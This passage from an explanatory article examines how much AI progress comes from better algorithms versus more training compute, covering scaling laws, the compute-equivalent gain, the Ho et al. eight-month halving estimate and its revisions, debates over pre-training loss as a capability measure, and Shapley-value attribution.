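# How much of AI progress comes from better algorithms and how much from more compute

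## What it means to say that algorithms save compute

AI models have improved partly because developers train them with more computation every year, and partly because researchers have found methods and data that get more out of each unit of computation. Researchers call the gain from better methods algorithmic progress. They measure it as a saving in computation, meaning how much less is needed over time to reach the same level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate, that the computation needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The computation developers used for training grew even faster than this requirement fell.

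The split between algorithms and compute matters for forecasting AI because more compute takes more chips, electricity and money, while other developers can often copy a better method cheaply once someone has found it. Most of the research concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the definitions here apply to them.

### Compute, loss and the scaling law

A language model contains parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training the model predicts each next token in a text, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens,

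C ≈ 6ND.

The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To make one prediction, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six. This count leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which is a small share unless the model reads very long texts at once. Chinchilla, a 2022 model from the company DeepMind, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the research group Epoch AI lists it at 5.8 × 10²³. The largest training run in Epoch AI's public estimates, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

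In much of this research, performance means loss, L, which is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower loss is better. Perplexity is e^L. A loss of 2.53 is a perplexity of about 12.6, which means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 or 13 equally likely tokens.

Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

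L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the loss added by having a finite model, and the term with D is the loss added by having finite text. A formula of this kind is called a scaling law. The published constants were somewhat off because the fitting software had stopped too early. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed much of the data from a graph and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The form is still widely used, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes, though there are newer ones. The one in *Skaling* (2026) has smaller prediction errors in most of that paper's comparisons.

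With those constants, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens has a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356, or 2.53. Here it is beside two other models:

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.53 | 12.6 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 billion | 48 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.53 | 12.6 |

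Using a hundred times the compute lowers the loss by only 0.4. Researchers express better methods as such large multiples of compute because matching even a modest drop in loss takes far more compute.

The half-size model in the last row reaches the same loss as the model in the first row but needs about 20% more compute. On this fit, the best split of any compute budget between parameters and tokens is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The rest of the argument is about the curve showing the lowest loss that each budget can reach.

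### From a better method to a compute saving

Performance can be plotted as a curve against compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. A developer who uses more compute moves along the curve, while a better method shifts the curve to the left, so that the same performance takes less compute.

Suppose someone finds a way to clean the training text so that a model learns as much from one token as it did from two before. In the scaling law, 2D replaces D. Because compute depends only on the product of N and D, the new method reaches the same loss as the old one with half the compute, at every scale. A loss of 2.53 now takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10²⁰. A developer who still uses 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP gets the loss down to about 2.45, which would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁰ with the old method.

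Ho and colleagues built their estimate on the same idea. They let "effective" parameters and "effective" data grow by a constant percentage each year while the real N and D stay fixed, and estimated the growth rates that best fit published results. Their method cannot separate gains from better text from gains from better use of the same text, so the measured saving includes both. Estimates usually combine the two, which makes "algorithmic progress" a slightly misleading name. Anson Ho of Epoch AI prefers "software progress" for this reason in his essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

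The size of the saving is called the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines it by comparing the performance of two models. One is trained the old way, as efficiently as possible, with compute C, and the other has the same C and also the new technique. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated compute that the old way would need to match the second model's performance. If the old way would need five times the compute, the gain is 5.

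They devised this measure for post-training, the later stages, such as reinforcement learning, that prepare a model for use after its initial, general training on large amounts of text (pre-training). They warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help with everything, whereas teaching a model to use a calculator mainly helps with arithmetic.

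A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of its training method. A model trained with 10²² FLOP by a method with a gain of 10 has 10²³ FLOP of effective compute. This figure is meaningful only relative to a reference algorithm, the older method that the gain is measured against.

### Parallel shifts and changes of slope

The text-cleaning example moved the whole curve left by the same factor, so the old and new curves were parallel. A new method can also change the slope, and then the gain varies with scale.

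The algebra is short. Leave out the irreducible part of the loss and suppose that what remains falls as k₁C^(−s₁) for the old method and k₂C^(−s₂) for the new one. Let f be the factor by which the new method can cut compute and still match the old method at C. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (k₁/k₂)^(1/s₂) × C^(1 − s₁/s₂).

If the slopes s₁ and s₂ are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. If the new slope is steeper, the gain grows with compute. With hypothetical slopes of 0.075 and 0.1, f grows as C^0.25, so a gain of 3 at 10¹⁸ FLOP becomes 30 at 10²² FLOP. Below about 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain is less than 1, and anyone who tested the new method at that scale would conclude that it was worse.

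Even at a single scale, the gain depends on which method's compute is fixed. In this example, the gain is 3 if the old method gets 10¹⁸ FLOP and the new one has to match its performance. It is 4.3 if the new method gets 10¹⁸ FLOP and the old one has to match it, which is how Davidson and colleagues define the gain. If the curves were parallel, the two figures would be the same.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute, so any single multiplier applies only at a particular level of compute. Methods whose gain changes with compute are scale-dependent innovations, and the paper's experiments suggest that the switch to the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, was one. If a developer adopts a method whose gain grows with compute, and afterwards only adds compute, its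 measured gain over the old reference algorithm will rise each year even though its algorithms haven't changed. Measured against a reference that already includes the method, the same developer will show no algorithmic progress.

### Rates of growth

Some papers report algorithmic progress as a halving time and others as a factor per year. If the compute needed halves every T months, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year. An eight-month halving time therefore gives a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, a year, and a twelve-month one gives a factor of 2. Conversely, a factor of g a year gives a halving time of 12/log₂ g months, so a factor of 3 a year means halving about every 7.6 months. Small differences compound, so over ten years an eight-month halving time gives a factor of about 33,000 and a twelve-month one gives about 1,000.

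The standard source for the growth of physical training compute is a 2024 analysis by Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI. They found that compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6) between 2010 and May 2024 among "notable" models, meaning ones that had more than 1,000 citations, set a record on a recognized benchmark, mattered historically or had many users. The latest figure, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, is a factor of 5 a year since 2020 for frontier language models. The increase mostly reflects a different sample, since the 2024 analysis had already found a factor of about 5 a year for the largest language models after mid-2020.

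| Quantity | Factor per year | Doubling or halving time | Powers of ten per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute, frontier language models since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Training compute, notable models 2010–2024 | 4.1 | 5.9 months | 0.61 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, eight-month estimate | 2.8 | 8 months | 0.45 |
| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.49 | 21 months | 0.17 |

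Effective compute is a product, so its growth factors multiply: 4.1 times 2.8 is about 11.5 a year. The logarithms in the last column add: 0.61 plus 0.45 is 1.06 powers of ten a year. By this calculation, physical compute supplies 58% of the growth in effective compute and algorithms supply 42%. With the newer figure of 5 times a year for physical compute, its share is 61%. Ho and colleagues did the same calculation for 2014 to 2023. They multiplied a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms by roughly million-fold growth in physical compute and got 22 billion, with slightly under two-thirds of the growth coming from physical compute. Shares of the improvement in performance are harder to work out than these shares of effective compute, because loss does not fall in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

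### Cheaper to train, cheaper to run, cheaper chips

Everything so far concerns training efficiency, meaning how many operations it takes to train a model to a given level. People often confuse this with the compute needed to use the model afterwards. Producing a token takes about 2N operations, so that compute depends on the model's size and not on how long it trained. Sometimes both improve. Chinchilla used the same amount of training compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that it performed better and took much less compute to run.

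But training compute and running compute can also move in opposite directions. The half-size model in the first table takes a fifth more compute to train but half as much to produce each token. This is worthwhile for a developer with many users, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that developers deliberately overtrain in this way. Asking a model to reason step by step saves training compute but takes more compute to run. Davidson and colleagues estimate its compute-equivalent gain at more than 9 on many benchmarks, with no extra training but about ten times the running compute.

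Hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, is separate from training efficiency, but any figure in dollars mixes the two. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance for AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. If the compute needed falls 2.8-fold in a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, the cost of reaching a fixed level falls about 4.2-fold. Sevilla said in 2024 on the podcast AXRP that someone had trained an equivalent of GPT-2, a 2019 model that had cost perhaps $100,000, for about $700. That 140-fold drop is not a measure of algorithmic progress, since the chips had changed too. Counting operations also misses some improvements. Gundlach and colleagues point out that FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the transformer's main steps, saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count.

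### Old levels and new ones

After a leftward shift on the graph, a developer can reach an old level of performance with less compute, or a higher level with the same compute. These gains are equivalent when the shift is parallel, but they differ in at least two cases.

If the old method levels off below the new method's performance, no amount of compute will let it catch up, so the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value at performance levels the old method can't reach.

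The other is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a 2019 model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation saves compute only in reproducing capabilities that a larger model already has. If the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can produce an approximation of it with much less compute, but it doesn't make the next 10²⁵-FLOP run produce a better model. Researchers also usually count only the small model's training compute, so including distilled models in a dataset makes progress look faster.

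## Estimating the rate from the losses of published language models

The eight-month estimate comes mostly from previously published results. Ho and colleagues collected the losses of hundreds of language models and fitted an equation that relates loss to a model's size, the amount of text it trained on and its publication date. They counted any reduction in loss over time that size and data didn't explain as algorithmic progress. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two of those colleagues, had used the same approach for image recognition in 2022 and found that the compute needed for that task halved about every nine months.

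### The data

The dataset draws on 226 papers and contains about 410 language models, each with a perplexity on at least one of three standard tests. Two of the tests, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, score models on the same Wikipedia articles but differ in vocabulary and training text. The third, Penn Treebank, is an older collection of newspaper text. Researchers have reported results on these tests for so long that a transformer from 2022 can be compared on the same passages with a recurrent network from 2014, an older design that reads text one token at a time.

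The equation uses each model's perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training-set size, and only about 231 models had all four. Some papers reported many similar models (one had 14), so Ho and colleagues kept at most three per paper, which removed about 50 more. They also excluded distilled models, compressed models, and models that look up stored text as they predict, because they expected the loss of these models to depend differently on size and data.

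The models span more than eight powers of ten in training compute, but few date from before 2017 or were trained at the largest scales. About 80% of the models whose training compute is known used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Chinchilla used nearly 60 times the top of that range.

### Effective parameters and effective data

Ho and colleagues start from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let effective parameters and effective data grow at constant rates:

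N_eff = N × e^(g_N(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D(Y − Y₀)).

Here Y is the publication date in years, Y₀ is a reference date, and g_N and g_D are growth rates. If g_D is 0.7, for example, one token does the work of two from a year earlier. Putting these effective quantities into the scaling law gives what the paper calls an augmented scaling law:

L = E + (A / N^a_param) × e^(−a_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^b_data) × e^(−b_year(Y − Y₀)).

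The exponents a_param and b_data describe how quickly loss falls with scale. The new constants, a_year and b_year, describe how quickly each term shrinks with publication date at a fixed scale. The growth rates are g_N = a_year/a_param and g_D = b_year/b_data.

Effective data doubles when e^(g_D × T) = 2, so its doubling time is

T_D = (b_data / b_year) ln 2,

and likewise T_N = (a_param / a_year) ln 2 for parameters. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add, and so do the reciprocals of the doubling times:

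1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

T_C is the doubling time of effective compute, which is the same as the halving time of the compute needed for a fixed loss.

The March 2024 preprint gives a_param = 0.068, a_year = 0.004, b_data = 0.040 and b_year = 0.036. With these values:

- T_N = (0.068 / 0.004) × 0.693 = 11.8 years
- T_D = (0.040 / 0.036) × 0.693 = 0.77 years, or 9.2 months
- 1/T_C = 1/11.8 + 1/0.77 = 1.38 per year, so T_C = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months

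The preprint's figure is slightly different, at 8.4 months, because the researchers refitted the equation to 100 random resamples of the data (bootstraps) and took the median result. The spread of those 100 results gives the confidence interval.

In this calculation, nearly all the progress is in the use of data, but that split is very uncertain because resamples with a high a_year have a low b_year, and vice versa. In the later version of the paper, the central value of a_year is slightly negative, which taken literally would mean that researchers got worse at using parameters. The combined effect of a_year and b_year is clearer, since their sum is positive in about 95% of the resamples.

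### Why a small drop in loss becomes a large saving

Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. This saves more compute when the scaling curve is flatter, because achieving the same reduction by scaling alone would take more compute.

The slope, however, is uncertain. The preprint's 95% interval for b_data runs from 0.023 to 0.062. Even if the yearly improvement in loss, b_year, were known to be exactly 0.036, the doubling time for effective data would be 5.3 months at the low end of that interval and 14.3 months at the high end, a difference of more than a factor of two.

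These exponents look very different from the 0.35 or so in the Chinchilla scaling law, mostly because the Chinchilla exponents apply only to the loss above the irreducible part, E. Ho and colleagues set E to zero because their data were too noisy to estimate it. In the earlier example, a hundredfold increase in compute lowered the total loss from 2.53 to 2.13, so the total loss scaled roughly as C^(−0.04). The new fit gives about C^(−0.05).

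The two curves have similar slopes over the range that contains most of the data, but they diverge below about 10¹⁹ FLOP and above 10²² FLOP. We therefore can't tell from this dataset which curve is right for the largest models, where the same drop in loss would correspond to very different amounts of compute depending on the curve.

### Choosing among 90 specifications

The augmented scaling law can let efficiency improve for parameters, data or both, and its constants, exponents or rates of progress can differ between the three tests. Ho and colleagues fitted 15 versions of the equation, each with six strengths of regularization (a penalty that discourages large coefficients), for a total of 90 specifications.

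They compared the equations by leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one language model from the data, fits the equation to the rest, predicts the missing model's loss and records the squared error. It repeats this for every language model and averages the errors. An equation that is more flexible than necessary tends to do badly because it fits quirks of the remaining data.

The table gives the lowest average error that each of several equations reached at any penalty strength in the later version of the paper. The researchers ran the last two equations as baselines.

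| Equation | What it allows | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model 10 | Separate constants and separate rates of progress for each test | 0.042 |
| Model 13 | One rate of progress, but different scaling exponents for transformers | 0.044 |
| Model 15 | Steady gains in efficiency and exponents that change over time | 0.046 |
| Model 7 (preferred) | Separate constants for each test, one rate of progress | 0.047 |
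| Model 14 | Progress only through exponents that change over time | 0.051 |
| Model 17 | No progress over time, but different exponents for transformers | 0.057 |
| Model 16 | No algorithmic progress | 0.063 |

Ho and colleagues chose model 7 over model 10 because it predicts nearly as well with fewer parameters and gives a single rate of progress instead of one for each test. Model 7's predictions account for about 91% of the variation in losses not used to fit it.

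That is less precise than it sounds, because most of the variation comes from differences in scale. An average squared error of 0.047 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.22 in loss, or roughly 25% in perplexity, while a year of progress lowers perplexity by only about 10%. The time trend shows up only across many models, and adding it to the fit reduces the typical miss from 0.25 to 0.22.

The equations with changing exponents matter because they allow for innovations that save more compute at some scales than at others, in which case no single halving time applies at every scale. The paper's text reports that model 7 narrowly beat models 13 to 15, which was true in the preprint. After the researchers revised the data, models 13 and 15 came out slightly ahead. The differences are so small that the data fit a constant saving and a scale-dependent one about equally well.

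The paper argues that exponents changing steadily over time contributed little, because model 14 predicts about as badly as an equation with no progress, and model 15 attributes most of the progress to ordinary efficiency gains. This test may be weaker than it looks. The printed formula makes the exponents depend on the logarithm of the year. If this is the calendar year, the logarithm rises by only 0.005 between 2012 and 2023, so the exponents can hardly change without a large coefficient, which the penalty discourages. In the revised results, model 14's error is 0.051 with no penalty and about 0.064 with any penalty, even the smallest.

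### Before and after 2017

Model 7 assumes one constant rate from 2012 to 2023. To check this, Ho and colleagues let the rate differ before and after a chosen year, and tried every year from 2016 to 2020. When they split the period at the start of 2017, progress was much faster afterwards. With the other years, it was usually only slightly faster.

This result is weak evidence that the transformer, which appeared in 2017, changed the pace of progress. Moving the line to 2016 or 2018 reassigns only some of the models, so a real change should still be visible. The early data are also sparse. The researchers concluded that they had no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and that their method could easily miss a smaller one. They found some evidence against a slowdown after the transformer, because the estimated rate was if anything a little higher from 2018 on.

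### Two versions of the estimate

The abstracts of the preprint and of the version published later in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, both give a rounded figure of "approximately every 8 months", but the underlying numbers changed by more than this rounding shows.

| | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halving time, model 7 | 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3) |
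| Halving time across equations | 7.8 months (95% interval 1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (90% interval 1.7 to 22.5) |
| Compute-equivalent gain of the transformer | 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) | 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5) |
| Compute-equivalent gain of Chinchilla's scaling law | 1.75 to 4 | 1.25 to 1.6 |

Switching from 95% to 90% intervals hides some of the increase in uncertainty. Ho and colleagues' 95% intervals are 2.4 to 14.8 months for model 7 in the later version and 0.9 to 24.6 months across equations.

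The later version corrects errors in the data, which changed the result for model 7. It also combines the equations differently. The preprint pooled the ten best pairs of equation and penalty, so one equation could count several times. The later version uses each equation once, with its best penalty, and so reflects more of the disagreement between equations.

A halving time of 8.4 months means that efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year, and 6.1 months means 3.9-fold. The wider interval, from about 2 to 22 months, corresponds to growth of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end.

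They also tried other ways of handling the data. Letting loss depend on vocabulary size gave an estimate of 5.5 months, estimating the irreducible loss instead of setting it to zero gave 5.4, and modelling the similarity of results from the same paper gave 4.5. All three are well within the interval for model 7.

The result is more sensitive to what counts as training data. In the main analysis, D is the size of the dataset, regardless of how many passes the training makes over it. Some of the older results come from papers that report hundreds of passes over the same text, and for these 6ND understates the training compute. When the researchers counted tokens again on each pass, the halving time fell to 3.0 months. When they also assumed a single pass wherever a paper gave no number, it was 1.7 months, with an interval that included negative values, meaning no detectable progress. They kept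 dataset size for D partly because repeated passes soon stop helping much.

A more direct check gives slower progress. It compares the training compute of an earlier model with that of later models that reached about the same loss. The halving time was 11.7 months with the 2019 model Megatron-LM as the reference, and 16.6 months with ALiBi, a later model with a lower loss. In the preprint, it was 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher. These comparisons don't require a scaling law, but each uses only a handful of models, and the result depends heavily on the choice of reference.

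Better methods and bigger training runs arrived together, a more basic difficulty that none of these checks removes. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) adds that developers may choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are, which would bias the estimate.

### Changes in how researchers test models

A drop in reported perplexity can also come from a change in the test procedure. Ho and colleagues collected examples from other papers. Predicting pieces of words instead of whole words cut one recurrent network's perplexity by about 30%. Undoing some odd formatting in WikiText-103 cut perplexity by about 10%, as much as a year of estimated progress. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data, without changing its total size, lowered one model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59.

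Such changes would only add noise if they came at random dates, but they would make progress look too fast if researchers gradually adopted more favourable procedures. Ho and colleagues doubt that changes in procedure could produce a 10% improvement year after year. They also refitted the equation using only the models, about 85% of the total, that had trained on a test's official training text and not on the text used for scoring. This gave an estimate of 5.7 months.

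Language models usually predict text better when they can use more of the preceding text, and the amount they can read at once has grown over the years. By the paper's rough calculation, longer contexts could have lowered loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. It is partly a matter of definition whether this effect distorts the estimate or counts as algorithmic progress, since researchers had to invent methods that made long contexts practical.

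### The 22,000-fold gain

The paper estimates that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to using about 22,000 times more compute. This figure follows from the halving time of 7.5 months, since nine years contain 14.4 such periods and 2^14.4 is about 22,000.

Compounding over so many periods magnifies any error in the halving time. A halving time of 8.4 months would give a gain of 7,400 times instead, and 6.1 months would give about 210,000. At 22 months, the slow end of the interval, the gain would be about 30. At 2 months it would be over 10¹⁶, which is implausible.

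Ho and colleagues point out that they never observed a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, between any two models in their data. Such a gain would have been hard to observe. If a 2023 model reached some loss with 10²⁰ FLOP, a model using 2014 methods would have needed 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match it. That is nearly four times the compute used to train Chinchilla, and nobody was training on that scale in 2014.

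If a 2014 model took 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, the estimated gain implies that modern methods should match it with 4.5 × 10¹³ FLOP, enough to train a model with a million parameters on fewer than eight million tokens. Ho and colleagues say their work offers no compelling evidence that models so small could do this. Some recent methods may bring little benefit at small scale, where recurrent networks can be more efficient than transformers. The estimated gain depends on both a fitted trend and an assumption that the trend applies equally at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues later tested that assumption by training models with old and new methods.

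### The transformer and the Chinchilla scaling law

An equation with a smooth trend cannot show how much a particular invention contributed. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated the transformer's effect by adding a constant that multiplies the loss of every transformer by the same factor. The dataset has 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. In the fitted equation, transformers have a loss about 5.4% lower than other models with the same size, data and publication date.

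To convert this into a compute-equivalent gain, they calculated how much N and D could shrink before the advantage disappeared. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the factor was 9.6. Such a large factor for such a small change in loss implies that loss falls very slowly with compute, as about C^(−0.025). The gain equals roughly two years of progress at the average rate, or 23% of the 22,000-fold total on a logarithmic scale.

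This method could not have detected a large change in the transformer's advantage with scale, because it makes the percentage reduction in loss the same for every transformer. The small increase in the estimated gain, from 8.4 at 10²² FLOP to 9.6 at 10²⁵, comes from the flattening of the curve. Three of the other equations give notably larger gains. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that a transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 model to reach the same performance in translating English to French.

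It is unclear how much progress the data would show without the transformer. When Ho and colleagues fitted the equation only to models that weren't transformers, the preprint's central estimate was 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8, so the data are compatible with steady improvement or with none. The cross-validation results suggest that the transformer contributed substantially. Model 17 has no trend over time and only allows transformers to scale differently, but it closes about two-fifths of the gap in error between the equation with no progress and model 7.

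Ho and colleagues separately calculated the value of the Chinchilla scaling law. Developers who followed the earlier scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues built large models and trained them on little text; GPT-3 was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter. For a range of compute budgets, Ho and colleagues calculated the lowest loss predicted by each law, and then how much less compute a model trained according to the Chinchilla law would need to match the older law's loss. The preprint reported compute savings of up to a factor of 4, which led Epoch AI to describe the discovery as equivalent to 8 to 16 months of progress. The revised version reported factors of 1.25 to 1.6, equivalent to about two to five months. In both versions the gain increases with compute, so the Chinchilla law is a small example of a scale-dependent innovation.

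### What loss measures and what it leaves out

Loss has large practical advantages for a study that covers eleven years, because researchers reported it throughout the period and it fits directly into scaling laws. There is also a theoretical case for it, since a model has to learn whatever makes text predictable, including grammar, facts and the steps of an argument, to predict text well. A program can also use a model's predictions to compress text, storing a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so a model with lower loss compresses text better.

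Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the strongest version of this case in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code. That loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76, according to OpenAI figures reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki proposes limits on AI development based partly on this measure.

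Anthropic's reply came in December from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. His main objection is that it does not register what models learn later through reinforcement learning, such as solving science problems and writing code. His examples, as the Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets them out, compare pre-training loss with Anthropic's own index of capability:

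| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 is far more capable. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, yet it scores well below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss and score 130, 133 and 140.

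Kaplan's other two objections are that developers could change the measured loss through how they train the model or format the test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. These objections apply more to using loss as a limit than to using it to measure past progress, although Ho and colleagues encountered the same formatting problem in their data.

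The amount of progress that loss doesn't measure probably depends on the period. Few of the models in the 2012–2023 dataset owed much to reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) gives an estimate for recent models. Ivanov fitted the scores of 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their release dates and the loss of the underlying pre-trained models. The scores were from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. With loss held constant, they rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace (95% interval 35% to 75%) came without any improvement in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of the leading companies' private models.

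If it is, the eight-month figure describes only part of recent algorithmic progress. A discovery that made reinforcement learning ten times more efficient would not change the figure.

Loss is also hard to compare between developers. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of e^(−6). If the word is one token, the loss is 6. If the model splits it into two tokens, the average loss per token is 3, although it predicted the word equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so their loss per token looks better than it should. This was less of a problem for Ho and colleagues, because most models tested on the same benchmark used similar vocabularies. Ivanov adjusted for it, and found that it made little difference whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text.

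OpenAI's losses have started falling faster since the period that Ho and colleagues studied. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the company's published losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The faster fall could come from better methods, more compute or both, and separating them would require figures for the compute used to train each model.

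## How Shapley values divide the credit between compute and algorithms

A halving time measures how fast methods improved. To find out how much of the total improvement came from better methods, researchers also have to divide each drop in loss between methods and compute. There is no single correct division, because how much a better method lowers loss depends on how much compute is used.

### Why the order matters

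Suppose the reducible loss, meaning the part above the irreducible loss E, equals 10(CA)^(−0.1). C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, and both start at 1. Compute then grows 10,000-fold and algorithmic efficiency grows 100-fold. The formula gives a reducible loss for each combination of old and new:

| | Old algorithms | New algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old compute | 10.00 | 6.31 |
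| New compute | 3.98 | 2.51 |

In total, the loss falls by 7.49. If the algorithms change first, they lower it by 3.69, or 49% of the total. If compute grows first, it lowers the loss to 3.98, and the new algorithms then lower it by only 1.47, or 20% of the total.

In both cases, the algorithms reduce the compute needed by the same factor of 100. But each further multiplication of effective compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so either factor gets less credit when it comes second. The order wouldn't matter if loss were the sum of a compute term and an algorithm term, but scaling laws don't have that form.

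### The Shapley value

In 1951 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. Each member gets the average of what they add over all the orders in which the members could join. Here the members are compute and algorithms, and there are only two orders. If v stands for the drop in loss that a set of changes produces, the Shapley value of the algorithms is

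½ × v(algorithms) + ½ × [v(both) − v(compute)].

That is half of 3.69 plus half of 1.47, or 2.58, which is 34% of the total drop. Compute gets the other 66%.

With n factors there are n! orders, and the Shapley value of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other factors, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

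Shapley's rule is the only way of dividing the credit that has all four of these properties. The shares add up to the total gain. Interchangeable factors get equal shares. A factor that never changes the result gets nothing. If the gain is the sum of two separate gains, each factor's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two.

Another way to divide the credit is to follow both factors as they grow together. Effective compute grows by six powers of ten, two of which come from algorithms. If both factors grow at steady rates, algorithms supply a third of the growth at every moment, so they get a third of the credit for each small drop in loss and 33% of the total. This split by logarithms of effective compute almost agrees with the Shapley share here.

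Whether the two orders agree depends on the unit of performance. With the logarithm of reducible loss, algorithms get exactly a third of the credit in either order. With perplexity, their Shapley share rises to 49%, the average of 98% of the fall in perplexity when they come first and 0.2% when they come second. The gap is this large because almost any improvement to a very bad model removes most of its perplexity. This example exaggerates the difference by starting from an extremely high loss, but the four properties don't determine which unit to use.

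On some scales, the split doesn't depend on whether compute or algorithms are counted first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models tested on different benchmarks on a common capability scale and finds that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If better algorithms simply multiply effective compute, each factor adds the same amount of capability in either order, so its Shapley share equals its share of the increase in the logarithm of effective compute.

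### A method that needs more compute

In the first example, algorithms help at every scale. Suppose instead that a new method is useless with the old amount of compute. Capability rises by 3 with more compute alone, by 0 with the new method alone, and by 6 with both.

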